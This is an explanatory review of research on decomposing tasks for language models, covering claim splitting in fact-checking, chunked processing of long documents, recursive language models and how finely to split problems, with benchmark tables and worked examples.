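Many fact-checking systems split a text more finely than Zhang and colleagues did, into separate claims within each sentence. Research since 2024 gives little reason to expect that splitting this finely helps in general. It has sometimes helped weak checkers and often harmed stronger ones, and its effect has depended heavily on how well the system wrote the claims and what evidence it gave with them.

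*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) shows how a split can go wrong, using a passage about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter jet. The passage ends by saying that the aircraft's success will depend on several factors. One splitting method, FactScore, turned part of this into "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which doesn't say what the factor affects. Another, VeriScore, left out the final sentence.

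They then tested three splitting methods in a full system. GPT-4o-mini split the text into claims, a search engine or Wikipedia index supplied evidence for each claim, and a checker scored how well the evidence supported it. AlignScore and MiniCheck are specialised checkers, while GPT-4o-mini is a small general model. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts. Guessing would score 50%.

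| Texts and checker | No split | VeriScore | WiCE method | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

The researchers conclude that splitting generally helps weaker checkers and tends to harm stronger ones. The table roughly supports this, though the gains are all below 2.2 points and the largest loss is 8.9 points.

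Much of the loss came from bad splits. When the researchers had a model review FactScore's claims for faults such as omissions and vague wording, and then revise the claims, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly better than its result without a split.

The system also used a more lenient rule than rejecting a text whenever one claim is flagged. It took the harmonic mean of the claims' scores, which run from 0 to 1, and accepted the text if the result was above 0.5. If seven claims score 0.95 and an eighth scores 0.2, the harmonic mean is 0.65 and the text passes. If the eighth scores 0.1, the mean is 0.46 and the text fails. So a long text can pass despite one moderately low score, even when the claim with that score is false.

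Because each claim had its own search, these results mix the effect of splitting with the effect of different evidence. *MiniCheck* (2024) avoids this problem by checking every claim against the same document. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's results and had mixed effects on specialised checkers. It also cost two to four times as much, because each statement usually contained two to four claims. The paper recommends against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

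Splitting helped GPT-4 on HaluEval, where each piece was a whole sentence from a longer summary. Most of the statements in the MiniCheck tests, by contrast, were probably short enough to check without splitting.

How a system splits a claim can matter more than whether it splits it at all. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) tested two ways of splitting claims, using small open models on four sets of claims. The first divided every claim into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. On FEVER, a set of mostly simple claims, this cut the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 88.7% to 61.1%. The second divided each claim into as many separate facts as it contained, and raised the same model's accuracy on FEVER to 93.3%. Across two models and all four sets, the second method was more accurate than direct answers in four comparisons and less accurate in four, with an average gain of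 only 0.3 points.

Their results also resemble the tradeoff between accuracy and faithfulness in question answering. They used a separate model to check whether the evidence cited for a "supported" verdict established the claim. On one set of news claims, Llama 3.1 8B was right 67.4% of the time when it answered directly, but only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts had adequate evidence. With slots and a second check against the full claim, accuracy fell to 53.8% and the share with adequate evidence rose to 68.1%. Some of the correct direct verdicts were therefore poorly justified.

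A model might check claims more accurately if it is given only the evidence each claim needs. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this with Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 claims. For each claim, human annotators chose the relevant sentences from news reports and gave a verdict. The model then judged whether the original rumour was true, using different combinations of this material.

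| What the prompt contained | F1 |
|---|---|
| Rumour and all the evidence, no split | 0.564 |
| Claims, each with all the evidence | 0.581 |
| Claims, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Claims, each with its own evidence and the human verdict | 0.627 |
| Claims, each with all the evidence and the model's own verdict | 0.434 |
| Claims, each with its own evidence and the model's own verdict | 0.596 |

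The clearest gain required hand-picked evidence and human verdicts, which a working system wouldn't have. In the first four rows, the claims shared a prompt, so those results measure the effect of listing the claims, not of answering them separately.

The fifth row is the closest to divide-and-conquer prompting. The model judged each claim in isolation with all the evidence, and a final call merged the verdicts. This scored far below the unsplit prompt, though the last two rows come from a smaller test set and aren't strictly comparable with the others. The model judged the individual claims poorly, with an F1 of 0.569 across true, false and unverified, so the final call was merging unreliable verdicts. The last row uses the same verdicts but adds the hand-picked evidence to the merging prompt, which seems to have let the model recover from many of the mistakes.

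Adding the list of claims lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on a larger collection of fact-checks from many fields, where no hand-picked evidence was available. It made no significant difference on claims about COVID-19.

Some results favor splitting. *CREDENCE* (2026), which presents a system for splitting claims, cites an earlier system, ProgramFC, that was more accurate than methods that checked the whole claim. ProgramFC searched for evidence on each sub-question and combined the verdicts with a program.

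Splitting also seems to help with extracting claims from a text. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports worse results for extracting facts from a whole response in one call than for extracting them one sentence at a time. The best configuration used Gemini 3 Pro and reached an F1 of 81.8 out of 100. It rewrote each sentence to make sense alone before splitting it into facts, which guards against fragments like the one about the Su-57.

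## Does splitting a long document help?

A program can split a long document into chunks and give the model only one chunk per call. This differs from checking a summary one sentence at a time, where every call still contains the whole article. Splitting the document has helped most on tasks that use nearly every part of a text, such as counting, and with models that handle long contexts poorly. Strong models can now find a single fact in a long text without help, and some do worse when a program makes them split the search. Splitting can also reduce accuracy when the evidence for one answer is spread over several chunks.

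### Three ways to lose points

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) names three sources of error. Task noise is the loss from cutting up the text and passing on only part of what each chunk contains. Aggregator noise is the error from combining good partial answers badly. Model noise is the error from the model's mistakes within a chunk.

To separate them, take four scores for the same task:

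- S₀ is the score of the correct answer.
- S₁ is the score if every chunk returned the best possible partial answer and the merge were as good as possible.
- S₂ is the score with those ideal partial answers but the actual merge.
- S₃ is the score with the actual partial answers and the actual merge.

The share of the full score that the system keeps is then

S₃/S₀ = (S₁/S₀) × (S₂/S₁) × (S₃/S₂).

The ratios on the right measure task, aggregator and model noise, in that order. If the four scores are 100, 80, 72 and 54, the ratios are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.75, and their product is 0.54. A model that made no mistakes within chunks would raise the score from 54 to 72, and a perfect merge would then raise it to 80. To get beyond 80, the program would have to cut the text differently or change what it asks the model to do with each chunk.

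The equation holds for any positive scores because S₁ and S₂ cancel out, so it predicts nothing by itself. It is also hard to apply, since measuring S₁ and S₂ requires ideal partial answers. Xu and colleagues instead infer which kind of noise dominates from how the score changes with chunk size. The last ratio depends partly on the merge, because a merge that ignores poorly supported answers loses fewer points to the same mistakes.

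### Why chunks might win beyond some length

Du and colleagues found that a longer context can lower accuracy even when the model can still find the information. Xu and colleagues argue that if this harm grows fast enough, splitting must eventually give better results. They define the loss as the negative logarithm of the share of the score that a system keeps, so that losses can be added instead of multiplying the shares. With natural logarithms, keeping 54% of the score is a loss of 0.62.

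The argument assumes that the loss per token from a single prompt rises without limit as the document gets longer. It also assumes that every chunk is the same fixed size and adds at most a fixed loss, including its share of the loss from merging. Doubling the document's length then doubles the number of chunks and the upper limit on the loss from splitting. If both assumptions hold, the single prompt must do worse than splitting beyond some length, however badly splitting does on short documents.

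For example, let T be the length in thousands of tokens, and suppose the loss is 0.0001 × T² for a single prompt and 0.005 × T for chunks. The losses are equal at 50,000 tokens. At 25,000 tokens, the single prompt keeps 94% of the score and the chunks keep 88%. At 100,000, they keep 37% and 61%, and at 200,000, 2% and 37%. Chunking scores higher than the single prompt on the longest documents in this example, but still much lower than it does on short ones.

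The researchers' own measurements give the first assumption mixed support. When Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, had to look up a value in a long list of random pairs, its accuracy fell from 91% at 64,000 tokens to 15% at 128,000, so its loss rose twentyfold as the length doubled. GPT-4o's accuracy at finding, say, the third-largest number in a list fell from 54% to 33% over the same range, and its loss rose only 1.8-fold. But GPT-4o missed a third of these questions even on lists of 1,000 tokens. If we subtract its loss at 1,000 tokens, the remaining loss more than tripled between 64,000 and 128,000.

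The loss can't always keep growing, either. On a question with four options, guessing is right 25% of the time on average, so the loss levels off at about 1.39. The small Llama 3.2 3B got 1% of the lookups right at both 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The assumption may therefore hold only over a useful range of lengths, while the proof requires it to hold at every length.

With enough chunks, combining the partial answers becomes a long-context task of its own. Merging in several levels keeps each prompt short but adds more places for mistakes. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) uses OOLONG, a benchmark that asks for totals and comparisons over long lists of items, to test a system that gives each model call at most 8,000 tokens. The paper reports that mistakes in labelling items and in merging compound as the lists get longer.

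### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

Xu and colleagues tested splitting on six tasks with five models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, the two Llama models and Qwen2.5 72B. Their program cut each text into equal chunks, and the same model worked on each chunk and merged the results. The table covers the two models with published scores for both methods on texts of 128,000 tokens. For splitting, it shows the lowest and highest scores across seven chunk sizes, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

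| Task (measure) | GPT-4o-mini, whole | GPT-4o-mini, chunks | Llama 3.1 70B, whole | Llama 3.1 70B, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value (accuracy) | 60 | 98–100 | 15 | 91–100 |
| Find a number by rank (accuracy) | 11 | 45–55 | 9 | 39–57 |
| Questions, open answers (F1) | 23 | 22–42 | 56 | 41–63 |
| Questions, four options (accuracy) | 31 | 33–48 | 23 | 15–46 |
| Summarise a book (ROUGE) | 13 | 8–15 | 19 | 16–28 |
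| Name a masked character (accuracy) | 19 | 12–18 | 18 | 4–17 |

Xu and colleagues say that when the task is to look up a value in a list, splitting the list gives similar results however many chunks there are. Their results were roughly similar across different numbers of chunks, but two models did far better with chunks than with the whole list. GPT-4o could not improve, because it found every value in the whole list.

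Splitting works best for finding a number by its rank. Both models were more accurate at every chunk size than on the whole list, and the lowest chunked score on this task, 39%, was higher than GPT-4o's 33% on the whole list. This supports the paper's claim that a weaker model with chunks can beat a stronger one without them.

For questions and summaries, the result depended on the chunk size. GPT-4o-mini scored higher with chunks than with the whole document at six of the seven sizes on open questions and at all seven on multiple-choice questions. Llama beat its whole-document score on open questions at only one size. On summaries, GPT-4o-mini gained one or two points at three sizes on ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. The upper ends of the ranges overstate the method's benefit, since a user wouldn't know the best size beforehand.

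Splitting lowered scores on the last task, where the model reads a script and identifies a speaker whose name the researchers have masked. The clues may include how other characters talk to the speaker in a different scene, and a model that sees a chunk with only one scene can't connect them. Both models lost accuracy at every chunk size, though the loss was as small as one point with the largest chunks. Scores on whole scripts were also low, so a better method could raise them considerably.

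Another way to shorten the context is to search the document for relevant passages and give the model only those. Xu and colleagues tried two search methods. Llama's accuracy at looking up a value rose from 15% to about 80%, still below its accuracy when the document was split into chunks. But its score on open questions fell from 56 to 38 with one method and to 14 with the other. Splitting makes the model read more text than searching does, but it doesn't depend on finding the right passages first.

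### What must each chunk return?

Asking the original question about each chunk can make a correct merge impossible. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and the list is split into {3, 20, 40} and {5, 17, 30}. The second-smallest numbers in the two chunks are 20 and 17, so the merge step doesn't receive the right answer, 5.

The fix is to return the two smallest numbers from each chunk. The merge then receives 3, 20, 5 and 17, and the second-smallest of these is 5. In general, finding the K-th smallest number requires returning the K smallest from each chunk, or all of a chunk's numbers if it has fewer than K. This works because a number among the K smallest in the whole list has fewer than K numbers below it, so it also has fewer than K below it in its own chunk and will be returned.

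When K is small, the partial answers are much shorter than the list. A median is harder to find this way, because combining the medians of the chunks can give the wrong answer. The medians of {1, 2, 9}, {3, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8} are 2, 4 and 7, and the median of those is 4. But the nine numbers run from 1 to 9, so their true median is 5. The median is the fifth number in order, so K = 5, but each chunk has only three numbers. Under the rule above, every chunk therefore returns all its numbers, and splitting saves nothing. A sequential method could work with less output from each chunk, by proposing a number and counting how many numbers in each chunk are smaller.

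For many questions about a document, the answers from each chunk aren't enough to work out the answer for the whole. A program can add up counts from each chunk, but to combine averages it also needs the number of items in each chunk. To count the different people in a novel, it needs their names, because the same character may appear in more than one chunk.

Xu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 72B the original prompt, told it that the input would be split into chunks for several workers, and had it write one prompt for the workers and another for merging their answers. The model then revised both prompts once after seeing examples that the system had got wrong. When the task was to find the second-smallest number, it correctly told each worker to return the two smallest numbers in its chunk.

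They compared the model-written instructions with simple manual ones, which sent the original question to every chunk and asked for the replies to be combined in the merge step. The model-written instructions scored higher on finding numbers and on multiple-choice questions, though the chart of these results gives no exact figures. The researchers credit better merging, but the workers' prompts also changed. If each worker returns only the second-smallest number in its chunk, even a perfect merge can't find the answer, so by the researchers' own definitions, much of that improvement comes from reducing task noise.

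The model's instructions could also be poor. One multiple-choice question had four options for how users would most likely dress for a master's graduation. The model instructed every worker to concentrate on one option without specifying which, and instructed the merge step to describe popular trends. Neither prompt clearly included an instruction to choose one of the four options.

### Notes in place of bare answers

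Overlapping neighbouring chunks is a simple way to reduce the harm from cutting, because fewer passages are split between two calls. Xu and colleagues tried this with Llama, using chunks of 16,000 tokens and an overlap of 1,000. The score fell from 63 to 54 on open questions and rose from 24 to 25 on summaries, while accuracy on masked characters stayed at 7%. An overlap can help only when related passages are close together.

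*LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model to extract the relevant facts from each chunk and give its reasoning, an answer and a confidence score out of 5. The program drops any chunk the model marks as containing nothing useful. If the notes from the remaining chunks are too long to merge at once, the model condenses them in groups, in the same format, until they fit.

Splitting can still work for questions that depend on several chunks, provided the merge step receives the relevant fact from each. Suppose one chunk says Anna works for a firm called Northline, another says Northline has its offices in Bergen, and the question is where Anna's employer is based. Neither chunk is enough to answer it, but the two facts together are. However, the model reading about Bergen doesn't have the information that Anna works for Northline, so it may treat its chunk as irrelevant.

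The model uses the confidence scores to resolve contradictions between chunks. Since it scores each chunk in a separate call, a 4 from one call might mean the same as a 3 from another. The researchers therefore put a worked example in every prompt, about Jerry, who is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete. "Jerry can swim" gets 5 points, "Jerry will become an athlete in the future" gets 3.5, and "Jerry can play chess" gets 0.

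On nine tasks from InfiniteBench, whose texts average more than 100,000 tokens, Qwen2 72B averaged 54.7 when given the whole text and 66.0 when it processed the text in chunks. More than nine-tenths of that gain came from two tasks. Its score rose from 29.0 to 98.8 on looking up values and from 23.0 to 46.5 on naming masked characters. It gained only 1.2 points on open questions and 0.5 on summaries, and its score on finding numbers fell from 59.7 to 54.3.

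Xu and colleagues had concluded that splitting falls short on tasks like identifying masked characters, however good the model is, and they took their version of the task from the same benchmark. But with fuller notes, a similar model got twice as many right by splitting as it did with the whole script, so the limit seems to come partly from what the notes on each chunk leave out. Fuller notes may not help every model, though, since Llama 3 70B reached only 17.5 with the same method.

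The method's structured notes helped Llama more than the worked example for confidence scores did. Removing the example lowered Llama's average on the English-language tasks from 41.2 to 39.2. Removing the notes as well lowered the average to 25.9 and the score on finding numbers from 91.4 to 56.0. The score on looking up information hardly fell, presumably because a bare answer from the right chunk is enough.

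Two earlier splitting methods did worse than LLM×MapReduce with the same model. Across the nine tasks, Llama averaged 68.7 with LLM×MapReduce, 53.8 with LongAgent and 16.0 with Chain-of-Agents. LongAgent leaves the merging to one randomly chosen member of each group of chunk readers. In Chain-of-Agents, the model reads the chunks in order and carries a summary forward. All three methods split the text, so the large differences come from how they carry information between chunks and combine it.

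### Letting the model choose the split

The methods described so far fix the procedure before the model receives the document. In a recursive language model, the main model chooses how to divide the text as it works. A program stores the document as a variable in a Python session and gives the main model only the document's length and opening. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, cut it up and send pieces to other model calls, often in a loop. It receives a shortened version of any printed output, writes more code, and finally stores its answer in another variable.

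This method is broader than divide-and-conquer prompting, because the main model can use the result of one call to decide on the next. It can also solve some problems with code alone, for example by searching for a keyword. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab therefore tested a version that could run code but not call other models. The table shows their results with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the other calls.

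| Task | Length in tokens | Whole document | Code only | Code and model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |
| Questions about a codebase | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |

The last two rows are weak evidence about whether splitting improves accuracy on texts a model can read whole. The research documents far exceeded GPT-5's limit of 272,000 tokens, and so did some of the codebases. Code alone provided most of the gain on both tasks.

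OOLONG is a better test because its texts fit in the model's context window. The model has to label each question in a long list by type and then answer a question about the totals. A keyword search can't label the entries reliably, and the version that could only run code did worse than GPT-5 with the whole list. The version that could also send entries to other model calls did best.

In OOLONG-Pairs, a model must find all the pairs of entries that meet some condition, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. GPT-5 almost completely failed at this on its own, even with only 32,000 tokens. Separate calls can label the entries and ordinary code can then compare them, so the model doesn't have to combine the results itself.

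Allowing the other calls to split their own pieces raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs further, to 76.0 with three levels. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, did worse on OOLONG with more levels, falling from 48.0 with one to 32.0 with three. It often wrote code with syntax errors, which the researchers say spread to the calls below when there were more levels.

How a problem was split also mattered on hard reasoning problems, even when the text wasn't long. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems whose parts depend on each other, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% as a recursive language model. Hints about how to break up the problems raised this to 65.6%. On mathematics, the recursive version solved 5.6% without the hints and 32.0% with them, compared with 26.0% for the plain model.

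### How well do the gains hold up?

Later tests of recursive language models have been less favourable. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, repeated three of the GPT-5 tests. On OOLONG, adding model calls to code raised the score by 2.5 points, compared with 20 in the original results. Code alone scored 5.7 points higher than code with model calls on the codebase questions, and 3.7 points higher on the research questions. OOLONG and the codebase test had only 50 questions each, so a few different answers can change a score by several points.

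The two studies also disagree about short documents. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab report that their method consistently beat GPT-5 alone on documents longer than about 16,000 tokens. Alizadeh and colleagues, who tested more types of question and a second model, found that the method often did worse than the model alone on documents shorter than 131,000 tokens.

The type of document may explain some of this. Alizadeh and colleagues found that recursion helped more with codebases and structured data than with dialogues and ordinary documents. A codebase is already split into files, and the answer to a question about it is often in a few of them. A question about a conversation may depend on remarks scattered throughout, which are hard to pick out with code. Good results on one benchmark therefore don't show that a method will work on another.

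The same researchers suggest a different use for extra calls. They had the model write eight programs for each question and chose among them by how often their answers agreed, how confident the model said it was, and how much it had written. Even without calls on pieces of the text, this method scored 60.7 on OOLONG with GPT-5, compared with 53.0 for one run of a recursive language model. Some of the gain may come from using eight runs instead of one.

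Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, ran a smaller test with two open models and 20 questions per condition. Both models found a single hidden fact every time when they read the whole text at once. When run as recursive language models, DeepSeek v3.2 found it 85% of the time and Kimi K2 90%. With two levels of calls, DeepSeek fell to 70%. When asked for the "magic numbers" in a text, DeepSeek once listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead of the ones in the text.

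On OOLONG questions of up to about 65,000 tokens, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 alone and 60.0 with recursion, while DeepSeek scored 0 alone and 42.1 with recursion. DeepSeek had found answers without recursion, but it lost the points because it wrote long explanations where the test required a fixed format. Some of Kimi K2's losses with recursion were also formatting errors, such as printing a line of code instead of the answer. Because of these errors, neither comparison cleanly measures how splitting affects a model's understanding of a text.

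Splitting may also work better when the agents handling the pieces have better tools. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a main agent wrote a script that started many other agents, each able to read files, run code and split its own work further. With GPT-5, this system scored 81.4 on 199 OOLONG questions about texts of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. Published GPT-5 scores were 71.8 for a single coding agent, 64.4 for a recursive language model and 59.2 for the model given the whole document at once. The single agent tended to label entries with text-matching rules, whereas the new system had agents read them.

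Splitting's overall 22-point advantage over giving GPT-5 the whole document reflects both better accuracy and the ability to handle texts that don't fit. Nearly a third of the questions came with texts longer than GPT-5's limit. If GPT-5 scored zero on those, it must have averaged about 85 on the rest, where the system built by Lumer and colleagues averaged 87. If GPT-5 earned some points on the long texts by reading shortened versions, its average on the rest was lower, and splitting helped more there.

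Their system also did worse on longer texts. With GPT-5, it scored at least 86 on each group of texts up to 64,000 tokens, but between 53 and 80 on the longer groups. Each group had only about 15 questions, so the exact figures are unreliable. Counting was one of its weaker areas, at 69, because one mislabelled entry is enough to make a total wrong.

### Have newer models narrowed the gain?

Splitting gave some of its largest gains when models from 2024 looked up a value in a long document, but Zhang, Kraska and Khattab report that leading models can now reliably find a single fact among more than a million tokens. *Trained Agentic Context Management*, from October 2026, describes RULER, a standard set of long-context tests that includes such lookups, as largely saturated for the leading models.

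The gain from splitting also seems to be shrinking for questions that combine a few facts. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) found that reasoning models did as well with long, noisy texts as with only the relevant passages, so shorter contexts would have helped these models little.

Tasks that use nearly every line of a document have stayed difficult for longer. *Trained Agentic Context Management* describes OOLONG as not yet saturated, and GPT-5 scored clearly higher with splitting on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs in the original tests. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and much stronger models have since replaced it, so those results don't show how large the gain is today. Kimi K2's score of 86.6 on the shorter OOLONG texts suggests that some models can handle tens of thousands of tokens in one call on this kind of task, and lose accuracy when a program makes them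 split the text.

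## How finely should a problem be split?

Smaller pieces are easier for a model to handle, but there are more of them to get wrong and more answers to merge. The best size depends on the task and the model. For questions about long documents and for summaries, medium-sized pieces have usually worked best, and tests on about ten documents were enough to find the best size. One program solved a puzzle of more than a million moves by splitting it into single steps, but it had to collect several votes on every move, and the researchers supplied the strategy.

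### When do smaller pieces help?

Suppose a program cuts a list of items into equal pieces, and the final answer is right only if every item is right. As with the long lists of reviews, splitting makes no difference if the model's accuracy per item doesn't depend on the size of the piece. Smaller pieces help only if the model makes more mistakes per item in larger ones. They reduce accuracy if each extra piece adds its own risk of error, for example because it lacks context or because the merge has one more answer to combine.

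A simple formula can include both effects. As in the argument about long documents, define loss as the negative logarithm of the chance of success, so that the losses of independent pieces add up. Let a piece of m items have a loss of c + b × m², where c is the risk that comes with every piece and b × m² is the harm from its size. The total loss over n/m pieces is

n × (c/m + b × m),

which is smallest when m = √(c/b). With 100 items, c = 0.01 and b = 0.0001, the best size is ten.

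| Items per piece | Pieces | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 36% |
| 5 | 20 | 78% |
| 10 | 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 5 | 78% |
| 100 | 1 | 36% |

The values of b and c are invented, but they show that a rough choice can be good enough. Using pieces half or twice the best size loses only four points here, but the finest split does as badly as no split.

Some tasks don't need every piece to be exactly right. In *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) work out how errors combine when answers are merged in different ways. In counting, the error in the total is at most the sum of the errors in the pieces. It can be smaller, because one model call may count two too many and another two too few.

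In one test, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo counted the digits in a string of 200 random characters that had been split into pieces. The models answered without written reasoning, and ordinary code added up their counts. Both models' totals were more accurate when the pieces were smaller, as one would expect when a model can recognise a digit without any context and code combines the answers.

Finer splitting used more tokens, because every call repeats the instructions. If the instructions take L tokens and a text of n tokens is split into pieces of m tokens, the model reads n × (L/m + 1) tokens in total. With 300 tokens of instructions and a text of 200 tokens, it reads 500 tokens in one call, but 6,200 in 20 calls on ten tokens each. Splitting can still save time if the calls run in parallel. With four calls at once, Llama would have finished soonest with pieces of 50 characters, which gives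 each of the four calls one piece.

*Graph of Thoughts* (2023), which presents a method for arranging model calls in a network, suggests splitting a task until the model can usually solve each piece with one prompt. It also reports that combining partial results is usually easier than solving a large problem from scratch. Its advice on splitting is a sensible starting point for a handful of pieces, but many pieces that must all be right need higher accuracy. If each of 20 independent pieces has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%.

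### Chunk sizes for long documents

The table shows Xu and colleagues' scores at each chunk size on open questions (F1) and summaries (ROUGE), for documents of 128,000 tokens. Qwen has no score for the largest chunks because they would not fit in its context.

| Tokens per chunk | Chunks | Questions: GPT-4o-mini | Questions: Llama 3.1 70B | Questions: Qwen2.5 72B | Summaries: GPT-4o-mini | Summaries: Llama 3.1 70B | Summaries: Qwen2.5 72B |
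|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 128 | 22 | 44 | 32 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 2,000 | 64 | 27 | 55 | 40 | 11 | 19 | 18 |
| 4,000 | 32 | 39 | 55 | 44 | 15 | 23 | 29 |
| 8,000 | 16 | 36 | 56 | 48 | 14 | 28 | 23 |
| 16,000 | 8 | 37 | 63 | 48 | 15 | 24 | 18 |
| 32,000 | 4 | 42 | 54 | 42 | 11 | 23 | 19 |
| 64,000 | 2 | 39 | 41 | – | 11 | 21 | – |

The best chunk sizes for open questions were between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, or 4 to 16 chunks. For summaries, they were between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. With chunks of only 1,000 tokens, the three models scored 16 to 20 points lower on questions than with the best size, and 7 to 21 points lower on summaries.

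When 4,000-token chunks overlapped by 1,000 tokens, Llama's score fell from 55 to 53 on questions and from 23 to 19 on summaries. Overlap should have helped if small chunks do worse because they divide more passages between two calls. They may instead do worse because the merge has to combine so many partial answers, 128 at the smallest size, or because related evidence is too far apart for an overlap to put it in the same chunk.

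Very large chunks also did badly in some cases. Llama scored 41 on questions when the document was split into two chunks, compared with 63 with eight chunks and 56 with the whole document. Context length can't explain why two chunks did worse than the whole document, since each chunk is shorter. The merge may again be responsible, because merging means choosing between two answers when only one chunk may contain the evidence for the right one.

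Chunk size affected the other tasks differently. On multiple-choice questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 15% to 46% as the chunks grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, fell to 26% at 16,000, and was 31% with the largest chunks. Larger chunks were mostly better for naming a masked character, where Llama's accuracy rose from 4% with the smallest chunks to 17% with the largest.

Xu and colleagues choose a size by testing each candidate on a few random documents and keeping the one with the highest average score. They tried this in six cases, using the three models on both questions and summaries. With three documents per size, the chosen size matched the best possible score in one case and fell up to 8 points short in the others. With five documents, it matched the best score in four cases. With ten, it matched in five and fell one point short in the sixth.

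The paper describes three to five documents as enough for a near-optimal choice, but ten looks safer. Testing seven sizes on ten documents each takes 70 runs, or about 9 million input tokens, so it makes sense only for a program that will process many similar documents. The procedure also draws new documents for each size, so one size may do better because it happened to get easier documents. Using the same documents for every size would avoid this.

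The researchers kept all the chunks equally long so that length would be the main thing that changed between tests. Cutting at chapters or scenes would also have changed where related passages end up. Their results therefore don't show whether natural boundaries would work better than equal lengths.

### Experiments that change only the split

Few experiments vary only how finely a task is split. The clearest is *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026), a small test on value-added tax for sales within and between countries. Each case has five subtasks: classify the goods or services, decide which country's rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the customer accounts for the tax instead of the supplier (a "reverse charge").

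Santos assigned these subtasks to one, two, three or five workers, all using the same model, tools and checks. A worker is a model with its own prompt and share of the case. Most subtasks need the results of earlier ones, so the workers mostly run one after another, and the study doesn't test fully parallel subtasks. Each arrangement handled 40 invented cases five times.

| Workers | Accuracy | Tokens per case | Wrong runs | First mistake: country | First mistake: rate | First mistake: reverse charge |
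|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 11,317 | 56 | 23 | 0 | 33 |
| 2 | 83% | 14,590 | 34 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| 3 | 83% | 13,591 | 34 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| 5 | 77% | 15,845 | 46 | 6 | 1 | 39 |

Splitting the work reduced mistakes and changed where they occurred. A single worker often chose the wrong country, but this happened much less when each worker handled fewer subtasks. With five workers, nearly all the incorrect runs made their first mistake in the last subtask, where a worker that had done none of the earlier work had to combine all the results.

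These results are weak evidence that a middle number of workers is best. Santos had decided beforehand to accept that conclusion only if two or three workers clearly beat both one and five. Two workers beat one by 11 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 21), but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for several tests. Two workers beat five by 6 points (interval −0.5 to 12.5), which could be due to chance.

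Another result suggests that the size of the job wasn't the single worker's only problem. Santos also forced one call per case to time out, to see how well each arrangement recovered. With one worker, accuracy rose to 88%, higher than any of the splits in the main test, though each case used about 21,800 extra tokens. Something about restarting the whole job evidently helped, and a comparison of splits without restarts wouldn't show this effect.

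In a third test, Santos replaced one subtask's result with a wrong one in the correct format. This lowered accuracy in all four arrangements, with the largest drops in the finely split ones. A worker that sees only the earlier results is unlikely to detect that one is wrong.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) calls the best size of a subtask an open question and suggests that it may depend on how many parameters or layers a model has. If so, developers would need to measure it again for each new model. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (2024) cites earlier findings that putting several tasks in one prompt can improve the results on all of them, which is a reason to test coarser splits too. It suggests that starting with the smallest tasks and combining them may be easier than starting with the whole problem and looking for the right way to divide it.

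### Halves or one at a time?

The pieces of a problem don't have to be equal. A program can break a list of 64 items into single items by halving it repeatedly or by taking off one item at a time. Khot and colleagues' method for reversing lists uses halving, while least-to-most prompting adds one word at a time in the last-letter task.

Each merge turns two answers into one, so both shapes need 63 merges to reduce 64 answers to one. The shapes differ in how many later merges a mistake passes through and how much each merge has to handle.

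| | Halving | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Merges in total | 63 | 63 |
| Merges that an item passes through | 6 | 1 to 63, about 32 on average |
| Merges that produce more than 32 items | 1 | 32 |
| Items handled, summed over all merges | 384 | 2,079 |

If every merge succeeded 99% of the time, all 63 would succeed 53% of the time, whether the list was repeatedly halved or split by taking off one item at a time. But a model that has to write out a longer list has more chances to drop or change an item. If the model has a 0.01% risk of making a mistake each time it handles an item, halving gives a correct result 96% of the time, compared with 81% for taking off one item at a time.

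Adding one item can also be much easier than joining two long lists. In the last-letter task, it means adding just one letter. If each of the 63 steps succeeds 99.9% of the time, whatever the length of the list, all of them succeed 94% of the time. Halving does worse than that if its final merge alone fails more than 6% of the time. The better way of splitting therefore depends on what the merge involves.

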